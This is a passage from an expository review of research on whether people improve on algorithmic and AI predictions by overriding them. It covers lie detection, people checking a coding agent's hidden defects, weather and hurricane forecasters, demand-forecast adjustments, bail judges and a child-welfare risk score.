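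The kind of task may matter as much as the difference in skill. Liu and colleagues distinguish tasks in which people themselves define the right answer, such as whether a beer review is favourable, from tasks in which a later event decides it, such as whether a defendant reoffends. They describe an experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues as a notable exception to the usual pattern, because people with AI beat the AI alone. In that experiment, people judged the tone of reviews and answered questions from a law school admission test. On the reviews, people were right about 82% of the time and the AI about 84%. On the test questions, people were right about 58% of the time and the AI about 65%. A person can reread a review or work through an argument to see whether the AI's answer makes sense, but can't check in the same way whether a defendant will reoffend in the next two years.

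People and AI can also complement each other in decisions about the future. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), participants decided how much stock to order. Everyone started from the recommendation of a standard ordering algorithm. People who also had a language model's advice scored 0.534 on average, about 10% more than the 0.484 scored by the better of a person or a language model working without the other. The comparison covers all the decisions together, so it doesn't show whether people contributed most when demand was unusual.

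### Overruling a lie detector that is right 89% of the time

Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, tested what happens when the AI is much better than people at detecting lies. The 373 participants read ten statements, half of them lies, about events such as operations, car accidents and missed deadlines. For each statement, they saw an AI lie detector's verdict and gave their own on the same scale, which can be read as running from 0 (certainly a lie) to 100 (certainly true).

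The lie detector was fictitious. The researchers knew which statements were true, so they could set its verdicts to be right 89% of the time for some participants and 54% for others. They told participants the accuracy figure.

The researchers compared people with the AI using the *area under the curve* (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen lie. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ratings give 1.

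| AI's accuracy | AUC of AI alone | AUC of people with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 89% | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| 54% | 0.54 | 0.57 |

People with the good lie detector did far better than people with the poor one, so they clearly used its verdicts. But they would have done even better by simply copying those verdicts. People with the poor detector may have done slightly better than the detector alone, but the difference was not significant.

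When the AI classified a statement as a lie, participants moved the rating towards truth by an average of 19 points, but when it classified a statement as true, they moved the rating towards a lie by only 5. The higher the AI's confidence that a statement was a lie, the further they moved the rating away from its verdict. Loconte and colleagues had expected the reverse for the accurate lie detector. They suggest that people assume honesty by default and that accusing someone of lying has negative social consequences. Participants who thought they were better than the AI also moved further from its verdicts.

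The title's "reject" may be too strong, because participants may just have given the AI too little weight and been inclined to believe people. Someone who ignored the AI and rated every statement 75 would be 30 points away from an accusation rated 45 and 70 points away from one rated 5, so they would seem to reject the more confident accusation more. They would be 20 points away from both 55 and 95, ratings the AI gives to statements it classifies as true. Participants' distance from the AI's ratings likewise grew with its confidence for accusations but not for verdicts of truth.

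Either way, the overrides made the predictions less accurate. An earlier experiment by Bennett Kleinberg and Bruno Verschuere (2021), which Loconte and colleagues describe, had a similar result with a real model. The model alone was right 69% of the time, but accuracy fell to about chance when people could adjust or overrule its predictions. Most people are no better than chance at spotting lies, so they had little basis for correcting the model. Neither experiment used cases unlike a model's training data, but unfamiliar statements alone would not have made people better at spotting lies.

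### Hidden defects in working code

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) observed 36 people supervising a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits programs by itself. Each participant had the agent write six short Python functions. Two were correct, two had defects and failed the automatic checks, and two had hidden defects but passed the checks. Participants were told that the checks covered only basic functionality.

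| What the function should do | Hidden defect | Found and fixed | Average confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merged back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | Left out people's second class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Report each machine's latest status | Kept the first reading listed | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Order a waiting list | Kept a person's first listed request, not their earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
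| Merge duplicate tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Add up each member's charges | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

Participants easily identified the defects that made the checks fail, but they found and fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden ones (39%). They were almost as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed one. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. This is understandable, because people who never suspect a defect, like those who fix one, end up with code that has passed every test they could think of.

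People had a better sense of how carefully they had checked. Sixteen participants fixed one hidden defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost one point more thorough on the one they fixed. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though they must have spent some of the extra time on the repair.

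Participants could usually fix a defect once they recognised it, and most failures came earlier, when they had to think of what might be wrong. Few of the misses came from not checking at all, since in 65 of the 71 cases participants did something beyond the compulsory check, such as running an example or asking the agent to look over its own code. But they examined something that the task's requirements made risky in only 40 cases, and this produced evidence of the defect in 35. They recognised the defect in 30 of those 35 cases and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more defects by other routes.

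Feedback seems to have helped. After three tasks, participants saw how their code had done in fuller tests, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second. They recognised more of the defects, although they didn't check more often. Their average confidence barely changed.

A visible failure may also make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible one, but one of 11 when a correct function came in between. The second figure is weak evidence because it comes from only six people.

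### Correcting a system that does the task better

A person who is worse than a system at a task can still correct it if checking an answer is easier than producing one. For example, a participant could check for the refund defect by entering a charge and an equal refund and seeing whether the total came to zero, which is easier than writing the billing function. The people judging statements and those predicting what defendants would do had no such test.

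But someone has to know which test to run. Participants who called themselves beginners in Python fixed 17% of the hidden defects, compared with 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The beginners were no less confident than the others. An agent can therefore give beginners working programs that they are poorly equipped to check.

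The conditions were also easier than much real work in one respect, because two-thirds of the functions had a defect. People have less reason to check an agent that is nearly always right, and they miss more targets when targets are rare. In interviews before the experiment, one regular AI user said they checked a system's work at first and stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job. As agents improve, the remaining defects may also be harder to find, and the people checking may have had less practice writing the code themselves.

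## Do professional weather forecasters improve on their models?

Weather forecasters correct models' predictions as part of their job, in nearly ideal conditions for learning. They get new model output every few hours, can change it, and find out within days whether the change helped. Kahneman and Klein consider such feedback necessary for trustworthy intuition, and the people who forecast temperatures in unfamiliar cities never had it. Weather services keep both the original and the changed forecasts, so researchers can compare them over many years. If trained people can reliably improve on a good model, these records should show it.

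### How a forecaster works from a model

A physics-based weather model starts from measurements of the atmosphere and solves equations for how air, heat and moisture will move. Weather services often run a model many times from slightly different starting conditions, and call the set of runs an *ensemble*. Statistical programs then correct recurring errors, such as temperature forecasts that are too high for a certain valley.

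*Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center* (Novak, Bailey and colleagues, 2014) describes how forecasters at a national office in Maryland used model output in 2012. For the first 6 to 12 hours, rain forecasters relied mainly on observations, such as how moist and unstable the air was. Beyond 36 hours, they relied almost entirely on blends of several models, which they chose by judgement. They drew lines of equal rainfall by hand, and software turned the lines into a grid. For temperatures three to seven days ahead, forecasters gave each model a weight and then edited the combined forecast at up to 448 locations.

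So a forecaster can beat a particular model by leaning on a better one, without knowing anything that is missing from all of them.

### Two decades of rain and temperature forecasts

The office measures its rain forecasts with a *threat score*. Take every place where at least an inch of rain fell in a day or where the forecast said it would. The score is the share of those places where both happened:

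threat score = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms)

From 1993 to 2012, the forecasters scored 20% to 40% higher than the two main American models on next-day forecasts. Their lead over the European model was only 5% to 15%, but it nearly doubled between 2008 and 2012.

The forecasters' lead over the American models stayed about the same as both improved. The score of one model, the Global Forecast System (GFS), rose from 0.14 in 1993 to 0.25 in 2012. At that rate, the model would have needed about 13 more years to reach the forecasters' level. An earlier study had estimated that the lead was 14 years in 2001. The forecasters' yearly scores rose and fell with the models', with correlations of 0.91 and 0.88. Most of the progress therefore came from the models, and the forecasters added a fairly steady amount to the models' skill.

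Novak and colleagues compared the forecasters' temperature predictions with statistically corrected output from the GFS model. The forecasters' errors were 7% to 9% smaller than those of output released eight hours earlier, and 4% to 5% smaller than those of output released four hours after they had finished. Having later information therefore explains only part of their lead over the earlier output.

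Forecasters' lead over the models in predicting temperature shrank over 30 years, then grew again from 2005 to 2012. Novak and colleagues suggest that it recovered because forecasters began setting weights for several models in 2004 and had reliable access to the European model by 2008. Both changes concern choosing among models, so the lead could have grown without forecasters getting better at correcting any one of them.

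### Did forecasters help more in unusual weather?

Some meteorologists had suggested that people improve most on models when the weather is dangerous or unusual. The rain forecasts give this limited support. When predicting falls of at least three inches in a day, forecasters clearly beat the European model one day ahead in both 2011 and 2012. Three days ahead, they were not significantly better than any of the models, and in a few earlier years a model beat them.

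Forecasters' large changes to the predicted temperature are closer to Meehl's test of people who say "this one is different". When forecasters changed the corrected GFS temperature slightly, they reduced its error by about 5%. They rarely changed it by 8°F (4.4°C) or more, but when they did, they usually moved it in the right direction and reduced the error by about 15%.

That is a good record, but a 15% reduction in error is small for such large changes. If every change of 8 degrees had removed 8 degrees of error, a 15% reduction would mean that the original errors were about 53 degrees. Real errors are far smaller, so many of the changes must have overshot or gone the wrong way. The forecasters may also have made some of the good changes because another model disagreed with the GFS. Novak and colleagues accept that the comparison needs repeating with better models and with only the most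 critical weather.

### A corrected average that did as well

The forecasters' lead disappeared when Novak and colleagues compared them with the best automatic forecasts. For rain, the best was a program that combined two averages, one of a few detailed models and one of a much larger collection:

combined forecast = w × broad average + (1 − w) × detailed average

The weight *w* depends on how much the models disagree at that place, as a share of the largest disagreement on the map. Suppose the broad average is 20 mm of rain and the detailed average is 40 mm. The program forecasts 35 mm where disagreement is a quarter of the maximum, and 25 mm where it is three-quarters. The program then corrects the amounts for known errors and adjusts them for mountains.

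In 2012 this program did about as well as the forecasters at predicting one inch and three inches of rain, even though its forecasts for the next day came out an hour earlier than theirs. A corrected average of the European ensemble predicted temperatures five to seven days ahead significantly better than the forecasters did.

A rule can also vary its weights from case to case, which people often fail to do when they combine their own estimates with a model's. Staff did adjust the rule's nine settings about every six weeks, but they were improving it for all future cases, not overriding it in individual ones.

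Novak and colleagues still see a role for overrides. Statistical corrections work best on errors that repeat, and unusual weather has few past cases to learn from. They also cite the meteorologist Lance Bosart's warning that forecasters may lose the skill of spotting unusual cases as more of the work becomes automatic.

These results come from an office in Maryland that forecasts for the whole country, so they don't show how much local experience helps. Someone who has watched the fog in one valley for twenty years may know things that the Maryland forecasters don't and that are missing from the models.

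### AI models and record-breaking weather

The newest weather models are neural networks trained on decades of past weather. They don't solve the equations of physics, so they might fail on weather more extreme than anything in their training data.

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares AI models with HRES, the European centre's high-resolution physics-based model. It uses about 249,000 local records for heat, cold and wind in 2020, each more extreme than anything at that place in that calendar month from 1979 to 2017. Most of the AI models beat HRES across all weather, but HRES beat all of them on the records at nearly every lead time. The AI models' errors also grew almost in proportion to how far the weather exceeded the old record, as if their predictions were capped near it.

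Human forecasters might be able to use this by switching to the physics-based model when a record seems likely, but they would have to recognise such days in advance. In the comparison, the days were chosen after the records had occurred. A model that predicts records too often does well on such a test, because its false alarms are not counted. To check for this, Zhang and colleagues also chose days by what a model had forecast, and HRES still did better.

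Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted the false alarms for 2022 in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*. Their percentages imply these figures for every 100 heat records that occurred, across forecasts made one to ten days ahead.

| Model | Records it caught | False alarms | Threat score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics) | 53 | 99 | 0.27 |
| Aurora (AI) | 27 | 11 | 0.24 |
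| GraphCast (AI) | 30 | 30 | 0.23 |
| Pangu-Weather (AI) | 18 | 18 | 0.16 |

HRES correctly predicted about twice as many records as Aurora but raised nine times as many false alarms. HRES ranked first when Biegert and colleagues scored only the days with records, but last at longer ranges when they used a score that penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a similar miss. The models contained roughly the same amount of information about extremes and differed mainly in how readily they predicted them.

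Much of the difference arises because developers train these AI models to keep squared errors low, which a model does best by predicting the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose that the record is 40°C, and tomorrow has a 30% chance of reaching 42°C and a 70% chance of reaching 36°C. The average is 37.8°C, so the AI model never predicts a record on such days. A single run of a physics-based model gives one possible outcome, so it might predict 42°C on 30% of these days, though often on the wrong ones.

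Forecasts that give probabilities avoid this problem. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI ensembles with the European centre's physics-based ensemble on heat over land in 2022. Of the heat records set, 39–45% were hotter than every run in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for Google's WeatherNext 2. Statistical correction reduced the physics-based figure to 9–16%, but WeatherNext 2 still gave better probabilities. A forecaster who had learned to trust physics over AI for record heat would have been wrong about these newer models. The study did not cover cold or wind.

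### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Even when heat breaks a local record, the model's training data may include similar weather from other places. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) ran a stricter test in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They trained one AI model, FourCastNet, on different versions of the weather record from 1979 to 2015. One version was complete, and another left out all periods with tropical storms of about Category 3 or above. They then tested the model on 20 storms that had reached Category 5, the highest category.

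With the full training data, the model predicted these storms fairly well. When it was trained without strong storms, it predicted that these storms would stop strengthening at around Category 3, and that any already stronger than that when the forecast began would weaken. Removing a quarter of the data at random did not have this effect, so the smaller amount of data was not the cause.

Nothing in the output showed that the forecasts were wrong. The weakened model also predicted ordinary weather and the paths of storms about as well as the full one, so a forecaster could have checked it every day for months without finding a reason to distrust it. A forecaster might have become suspicious on seeing it predict that a storm would weaken immediately while aircraft measured rising winds, but the experiment did not involve forecasters.

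The model did much better when its training data lacked strong storms from only one ocean. After training without strong Atlantic storms, it could still predict some Category 5 storms there, apparently because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere. A forecaster may therefore be wrong to override a global model just because a storm is unprecedented in the Atlantic, since the training data may include similar storms from other oceans.

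### Hurricane forecasters and their models in 2025 and 2026

The US National Hurricane Center issues a forecast for every storm every six hours and publishes its errors after the season. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) covers 2025, the first season in which the center's forecasters used AI models. The table gives average errors for the Atlantic, in nautical miles for a storm's position and knots for its wind speed. HCCA automatically combines the forecasts of several models, weighting them by past performance and correcting their usual errors.

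| Forecast | Position, 1 day | 3 days | 5 days | Wind, 1 day | 3 days | 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official (human) | 31 | 81 | 169 | 9.3 | 14.6 | 20.4 |
| Google DeepMind (AI) | 26 | 67 | 173 | 9.4 | 14.6 | 21.9 |
| HCCA (blend) | 31 | 87 | 162 | 9.2 | 17.7 | 21.3 |
| European (physics) | 38 | 103 | 175 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 35.3 |
| GFS (physics) | 46 | 129 | 362 | 12.8 | 25.8 | 32.2 |

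The forecasters beat both physics-based models throughout. They predicted wind speed about as accurately as DeepMind's model, but would have predicted positions more accurately up to three days ahead if they had copied it. In the eastern Pacific, DeepMind's five-day position error was 87 nautical miles and the forecasters' was 112, though the forecasters predicted wind speed better.

Nobody knew beforehand that DeepMind's model would be the best of more than a dozen in 2025, so it is unfair to blame the forecasters for not copying it. The five-day Atlantic figures also come from only 59 forecasts, many of them for the same few storms.

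The 2026 season is a fairer test, because by then forecasters knew how well DeepMind's model had done. According to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), the model's position errors up to 6 September were as much as 30% smaller than the official forecast's at five days, across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. On wind speed, the model and the official forecast were again about equally accurate, and HCCA was more accurate than both. For two seasons in a row, forecasters with access to the model have predicted storms' paths less accurately than the model alone.

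### Storms that strengthen quickly

Forecasters have a better record on *rapid intensification*, an unusual, dangerous and hard-to-predict event in which a storm's winds increase by at least 30 knots in 24 hours. Cangialosi and colleagues found that, in Atlantic cases from 2023 to 2025 in which rapid intensification occurred or was forecast, the official forecasts had smaller errors than the models at almost every lead time. In the eastern Pacific, the official forecasts were among the most accurate up to 36 hours ahead, but some models and blends of models were more accurate after that.

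Forecasters also detected more cases of rapid intensification than the models did and had a better threat score. That comparison included only storms that intensified rapidly at some point, so it left out any false alarms about storms that never did. Forecasters can err in either direction. In 2025, they underestimated how fast Hurricane Erick would strengthen before it hit Mexico, and they predicted that Jerry would strengthen, but it did not.

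Even so, this is the best evidence here that professionals improve on their models in unusual conditions. Their advantage may not last, because the DeepMind model was available for only part of the third season.

National Hurricane Center forecasters predicted almost three days ahead that Hurricane Melissa would hit Jamaica as a Category 5 storm in October 2025. *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model* (Freedman, 2025) reports that they credited DeepMind's model with making them more confident. The center's director, Michael Brennan, says in ECO Magazine's *2025 Atlantic Hurricane Season to End with Seasonal Activity Predicted Ranges* (2025) that their forecasts of Melissa's strength beat every model at nearly every range. If so, the forecasters used a good model and improved on it. But the center's science officer, Wallace Hogsett, warned against judging a model by a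 single storm, and the same caution applies to judging forecasters.

### How much of the skill lies in choosing between models?

In 2025, the eight physics-based forecasts in the report had an average error of 116 nautical miles in predicting the positions of Atlantic storms three days ahead. The official forecast's error was 81, an improvement of 35. HCCA, an automatic blend of forecasts, had an error of 87, so as a rough estimate, automatic blending achieved 29 of those 35 nautical miles.

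Even the other six may reflect a choice between models. The forecasters could see DeepMind's predictions in 2025, but the center added DeepMind to some of its blends only in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). At five days, HCCA was more accurate than the forecasters. Over the 2023 to 2025 seasons, their Atlantic position forecasts were about as good as those of the best blends. Most of their advantage over a single model therefore seems to come from combining models, which a program can do about as well.

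Blending works less well when one model is right and the others share a mistake. KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) reports that in October 2026 conventional models initially predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards south-eastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model correctly predicted the western Florida Panhandle. An equal blend would have predicted somewhere between the two. A forecaster who could tell which model to believe would have done better, but following the model with the best record would also have worked.

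However, the model with the best record may be good at only part of the forecast. The European centre's AI model predicted storms' paths very well in 2025 but was useless for their strength. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found a milder form of this weakness in FGN, a Google DeepMind model. It predicted the location of about 90% of 41 storms in 2025 better than the European physics-based ensemble, but it tended to underestimate their strongest winds. Forecasters need to know about such weaknesses, but once they do, they can adjust a blend of models to account for them.

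Forecasters also have a reason to depart from the most accurate prediction. A model's predicted path can jump back and forth every few hours, and officials can't keep starting and cancelling an evacuation. The hurricane center therefore shifts its forecast gradually and accepts some loss of accuracy. When a model moves a landfall by 60 miles and the forecaster moves it by only 20, the official forecast is 40 miles worse if the model is right. This practice may explain part of DeepMind's lead. With Hurricane Lowell in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the smallest average error, but its predicted path swung erratically. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, judged that the official forecast had settled on the right path sooner.

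## Do overrides in courts, companies and public services improve on the model?

Weather forecasters usually learn within days whether they were right to change a forecast, but a judge who jails someone against a model's recommendation never learns what that person would have done if released. Most people who can overrule a model get feedback somewhere between these extremes, and researchers have studied several groups of them on the job.

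### Sales forecasts at four companies

Manufacturers and shops forecast demand for each product to decide how much to make or order. Software usually extrapolates from past sales, and staff then adjust the forecasts using information the software doesn't have, such as a coming price cut. In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009), Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues studied four companies and found that these adjustments improved accuracy on average at the three manufacturers, which made medicines, food and cleaning products, but not at the retailer. The counts below come from an earlier version of the study, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues' *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006).

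| Company | Forecasts | Share that staff adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines | 5,165 | 63% |
| Food | 2,360 | 92% |
| Cleaning products | 2,803 | 61% |
| Retailer | 55,740 | about 10% |

Fildes and Goodwin's average of 75% for the share of forecasts adjusted is misleading. Staff adjusted about 70% of the forecasts at the three manufacturers, but only 19% of all 66,068, because most of the forecasts came from the retailer, where staff adjusted a smaller share.

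At the manufacturers, the results depended on whether staff raised or lowered the forecast. The table shows forecast errors as a percentage of actual sales, before and after these adjustments.

| Adjustment | Number | Median error | Average error | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upward | 4,013 | 20% → 18% | 29% → 40% | 34% |
| Downward | 3,392 | 21% → 16% | 47% → 27% | 28% |

Downward adjustments reduced both the median and the average error. Upward adjustments slightly reduced the median error, which a few very large errors barely affect, but raised the average, so some of them must have made the forecasts much worse. Fildes and Goodwin attribute this to optimism, since the people who plan a promotion tend to be enthusiastic about it.

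Percentage errors also make upward adjustments look worse than they are. If a shop sells 100 umbrellas, a forecast of 300 is 200% too high, but no forecast can be more than 100% too low. *Measuring forecasting accuracy* reports that adjustments improved accuracy on average under a measure that treats forecasts above and below actual sales evenly, while the same adjustments appeared harmful on some traditional measures.

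Staff's upward and downward adjustments cut the manufacturers' average error by 3.6 percentage points. Fildes and Goodwin say the improvement would have been over 20 points if staff had made only the downward ones. That figure appears to be the average improvement for the downward adjustments alone. Averaged over all 7,405 adjusted forecasts, the improvement would have been about 9 points, more than twice the actual gain.

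Manufacturers' staff also chose the right direction more often when they made larger adjustments. For adjustments above the median size, they were right 74% of the time when they raised the forecast and 79% when they lowered it. For smaller adjustments, the figures were 55% and 63%. If the penalty is the square of the error and the model is always off by the same amount, someone who is right only 55% of the time lowers the average penalty only if they move the forecast by less than a fifth of that amount.

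Staff did not seem to learn much from their mistakes. They saw new sales figures every month, yet after adjusting a forecast in the wrong direction, they made the next adjustment in the wrong direction 33% of the time, compared with 32% for all adjustments. One likely reason is that none of the companies kept effective records of why staff had changed a forecast, so nobody could check which reasons had been good. People can also explain almost any movement after the event. Fildes and Goodwin retell a story that in December 2003 the news channel Bloomberg attributed a rise in US government bond prices to the capture of Saddam Hussein, and half an hour later attributed a fall to the same event.

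At the retailer, upward adjustments raised the average error from 32% to 65%, but staff were often not predicting the most likely sales. They might raise a forecast from 500 to 550 so that the shop would have enough stock in all but the busiest weeks. Such an increase can be a sensible decision about stock even if it makes the forecast less accurate.

Its downward adjustments cut the average error from 41% to 28%, but repeating the previous week's sales would have cut it to 25%, so overrides can improve on a model simply because the model is poor.

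*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) found a similar pattern in a larger dataset of about 147,000 forecasts pooled from six studies. Downward adjustments usually helped, especially large ones, while upward ones were more likely to do harm. There was only weak evidence that staff made good use of relevant information that the software lacked. They seemed to respond more to irrelevant or uninformative cues.

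### Promotions

A sales promotion is probably the closest business equivalent to the professor's broken leg. Staff know about it in advance and anyone can guess that sales will rise, but software that extrapolates from past sales doesn't take it into account.

In an experiment reported in *Judgmental forecasts of time series affected by special events*, Goodwin and Fildes (1999) asked people to forecast sales that promotions and similar events occasionally disturbed. Some participants were given a statistical forecast, which improved their judgement under some conditions. However, they often changed the forecast when it was highly reliable and ignored it when it would have been an ideal starting point for adding the effect of the event.

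*Analysis of judgmental adjustments in the presence of promotions* (Trapero, Pedregal and colleagues, 2012) examined 18,096 weekly forecasts at a manufacturer of household products. Staff changed 94% of the 1,515 forecasts for weeks with promotions.

| Weeks | Median error, software | Median error, staff | Average error, software | Average error, staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion | 47% | 50% | 59% | 97% |
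| No promotion | 31% | 31% | 53% | 58% |

Staff usually recognised that the software's forecasts were too low for promotion weeks. The software's forecasts were typically about 30% below actual sales, and the staff's adjusted forecasts were about 16% above. Many of the increases were reasonable, and those smaller than roughly three standard deviations of the product's sales tended to reduce the error. Larger increases tended to add to the error, and there were enough of them to make the forecasts worse overall.

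This need not conflict with the finding that large adjustments are the most useful, because "large" in the four-company study meant above the median, whereas the most damaging promotion adjustments were extreme. A forecaster who knows that a promotion is coming knows the direction of the change but not its size, whereas someone who knows about a broken leg knows both.

Trapero and colleagues then built a simple model with one extra input, whether a promotion was running, and tested it on weeks they had set aside. The table gives average errors, scaled by how much each product's sales normally vary.

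| Weeks | Original software | Staff | Model with promotion input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion | 0.96 | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| No promotion | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

Whether a promotion was running had been private information only because nobody had entered it into the software. Once the researchers did, the model used it better than the staff had. But a formula that combined the new model with the staff's forecasts was more accurate than either, so the staff must have known something more about particular promotions. A company might struggle to use that formula, because staff who know that a program will correct their figures may start to adjust them differently.

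### What would the person in jail have done?

Sales staff can always check whether their forecast or the software's was more accurate, because they see the actual sales whichever forecast they use. Judges deciding on bail can't always make this comparison, because if they keep a defendant in jail until trial, they never learn whether that person would have missed a court date or been arrested again.

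Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of the 80 (15%) miss a court date or are arrested again. Following a risk score would also have meant releasing 80, including 70 of the same people, nine of whom were among those 12. The judge jailed the other ten, so we can't observe how they would have behaved if released. The failure rate under the score could be anywhere from 11% (9 of 80), if all ten would have behaved, to 24% (19 of 80), if none would have. The judge's decisions could therefore be worse than the score's or much better.

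Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) faced this problem in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, which studied 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city. When they assumed nothing about the detained defendants, their data were consistent with anywhere from 0% to 98% of the judges doing worse than the score.

They solved it by using differences between judges. The court assigned judges to cases more or less at random within each shift, so every judge saw a similar mix of defendants, but some released many more than others. A lenient judge's record therefore shows what happens when people go free whom a stricter judge would have detained. The method has four steps:

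1. Take all the defendants whose risk scores are below some cutoff.
2. For each judge, find the share of these defendants released, and the share of those released who got into trouble.
3. Fit a line through the judges' results and extend it to a release rate of 100%. This estimates how often the whole group would get into trouble if everyone in it went free.
4. Repeat this for other cutoffs, then compare each judge with the score at the cutoff that releases the same share of defendants.

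The last step matters because a judge may disagree with the score only about how cautious to be. A judge who detains more people but ranks them by risk as the score does will have the same failure rate as a stricter version of the score. Any difference in failure rate between the judge and that stricter version comes from how the judge ranks people.

### Judges against a risk score

The city scored defendants on facts such as age and earlier arrests, and used the score to recommend release or detention. The 62 judges overrode the recommendation in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the people recommended for release and released 54% of those recommended for detention.

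Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the score at the same release rate, and that about 69% did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. Overall, the judges' decisions raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. The rate was 15.9% among the people they released, compared with an estimated 14.7% if everybody had been released, although releasing everybody would have led to more missed court dates and new arrests in total.

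These figures depend on extending the line correctly. The researchers tried several other ways to extend it, and in one of the more cautious versions at least 87% of judges still did worse than the score. The results were similar when they counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only new arrests for violent crimes, so the judges don't seem to have done worse because they cared about a different kind of failure. The random-release figure is less certain, with a standard error of 14 percentage points.

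The result is strong evidence about false alarms but weaker evidence about unfamiliar defendants. The city had built the score from its own cases and had updated it several times, so most defendants probably resembled those in the training data. A few judges might have been good at spotting the exceptions and still done worse than the score overall, as in Grove and Meehl's argument about disagreements.

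Increased public scrutiny did little to improve judges' decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, then returned to their usual rate. The rate of missed court dates and new arrests hardly changed.

### The judges who did better

About 10% of the judges beat the score, and their success was probably not just luck. Judges who did well against the score in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for statistical noise.

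Years of experience, a law degree, political party and how often a judge overrode the score made no detectable difference to whether the judge was in the better group. The only clear predictor was previous work in law enforcement, and judges with that background were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the group.

The data on each judge were too noisy to identify the best 10%, so Angelova and colleagues put a judge in the better group if the estimated probability that the judge did worse than the score was below 90%. That group therefore probably includes some judges who did worse than the score.

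Both groups used the score's inputs in much the same way, so the difference probably came from how they used other information. Judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video and usually lasted under five minutes, so most of this information didn't come from meeting the defendant. The report included facts that the score ignored, such as whether the defendant was homeless, and sometimes a court officer's note about mental illness or a threat to a victim.

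To test whether judges used such facts well, the researchers fitted a model to each group's decisions using only the score's inputs, a method close to judgmental bootstrapping. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, so they must have added something useful that the inputs did not contain. The other judges did worse than their model, so they would have improved by applying their own habits consistently and ignoring everything outside those inputs.

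In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money when deciding on bail, while the weaker judges said they gave more to demographic facts such as race. The weaker judges also put too much weight on an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little on the officers' warnings, which predict more. After a different defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they became much more likely to detain low-risk people, but their accuracy did not detectably improve.

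### Hiring managers and doctors

Angelova and colleagues also summarise field studies from other professions. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) found that hiring managers who overrode an algorithm's recommendations more often made worse hires. Abaluck and colleagues (2021) studied doctors who departed from guidelines for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Most of the departures were not justified by measurable differences in how patients respond to treatment, and many doctors' decisions were no better than random.

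Finkelstein and colleagues (2022) found that doctors and their close relatives follow guidelines on medicines less often than other patients do. Doctors presumably want the best for their own families, so this may be a sign that they know when a guideline doesn't fit. But the finding doesn't show whether their families are healthier as a result.

### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania gave the staff of its child-welfare hotline a new risk score. Call workers take reports of possible abuse or neglect and decide whether the county should investigate. The score runs from 1 to 20 and reflects how likely a child is to be taken into care or to be the subject of another call. If a child's score for being taken into care is 18 or more, a worker who doesn't want to investigate needs a supervisor's approval.

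The county later discovered that some database queries had been returning zero instead of the real figures, so the model had been calculating scores from incorrect histories. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used this accident to test whether people resist a faulty model. They recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were wrong enough to change the recommendation.

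Workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. This is some of the best field evidence that people can catch a model's failures. The model was receiving inputs unlike its training data, and nobody had warned the staff.

But the workers had heard the call themselves, and they could open the same county records that the model was supposed to use. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* points out that this access let them take the correct history into account. A worker who sees a low score and a long file of earlier reports has good reason to investigate, whether or not she realises that the score is faulty.

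Workers who ignored the score would also have seemed to resist the wrong ones, because their own judgement would probably agree with a correct score more often than with a faulty one. This may explain part of the result, as in the experiment where people who had never seen a model's predictions still agreed with its mistakes less often on young defendants. It can't explain all of it, because workers' decisions changed markedly after the county introduced the score.

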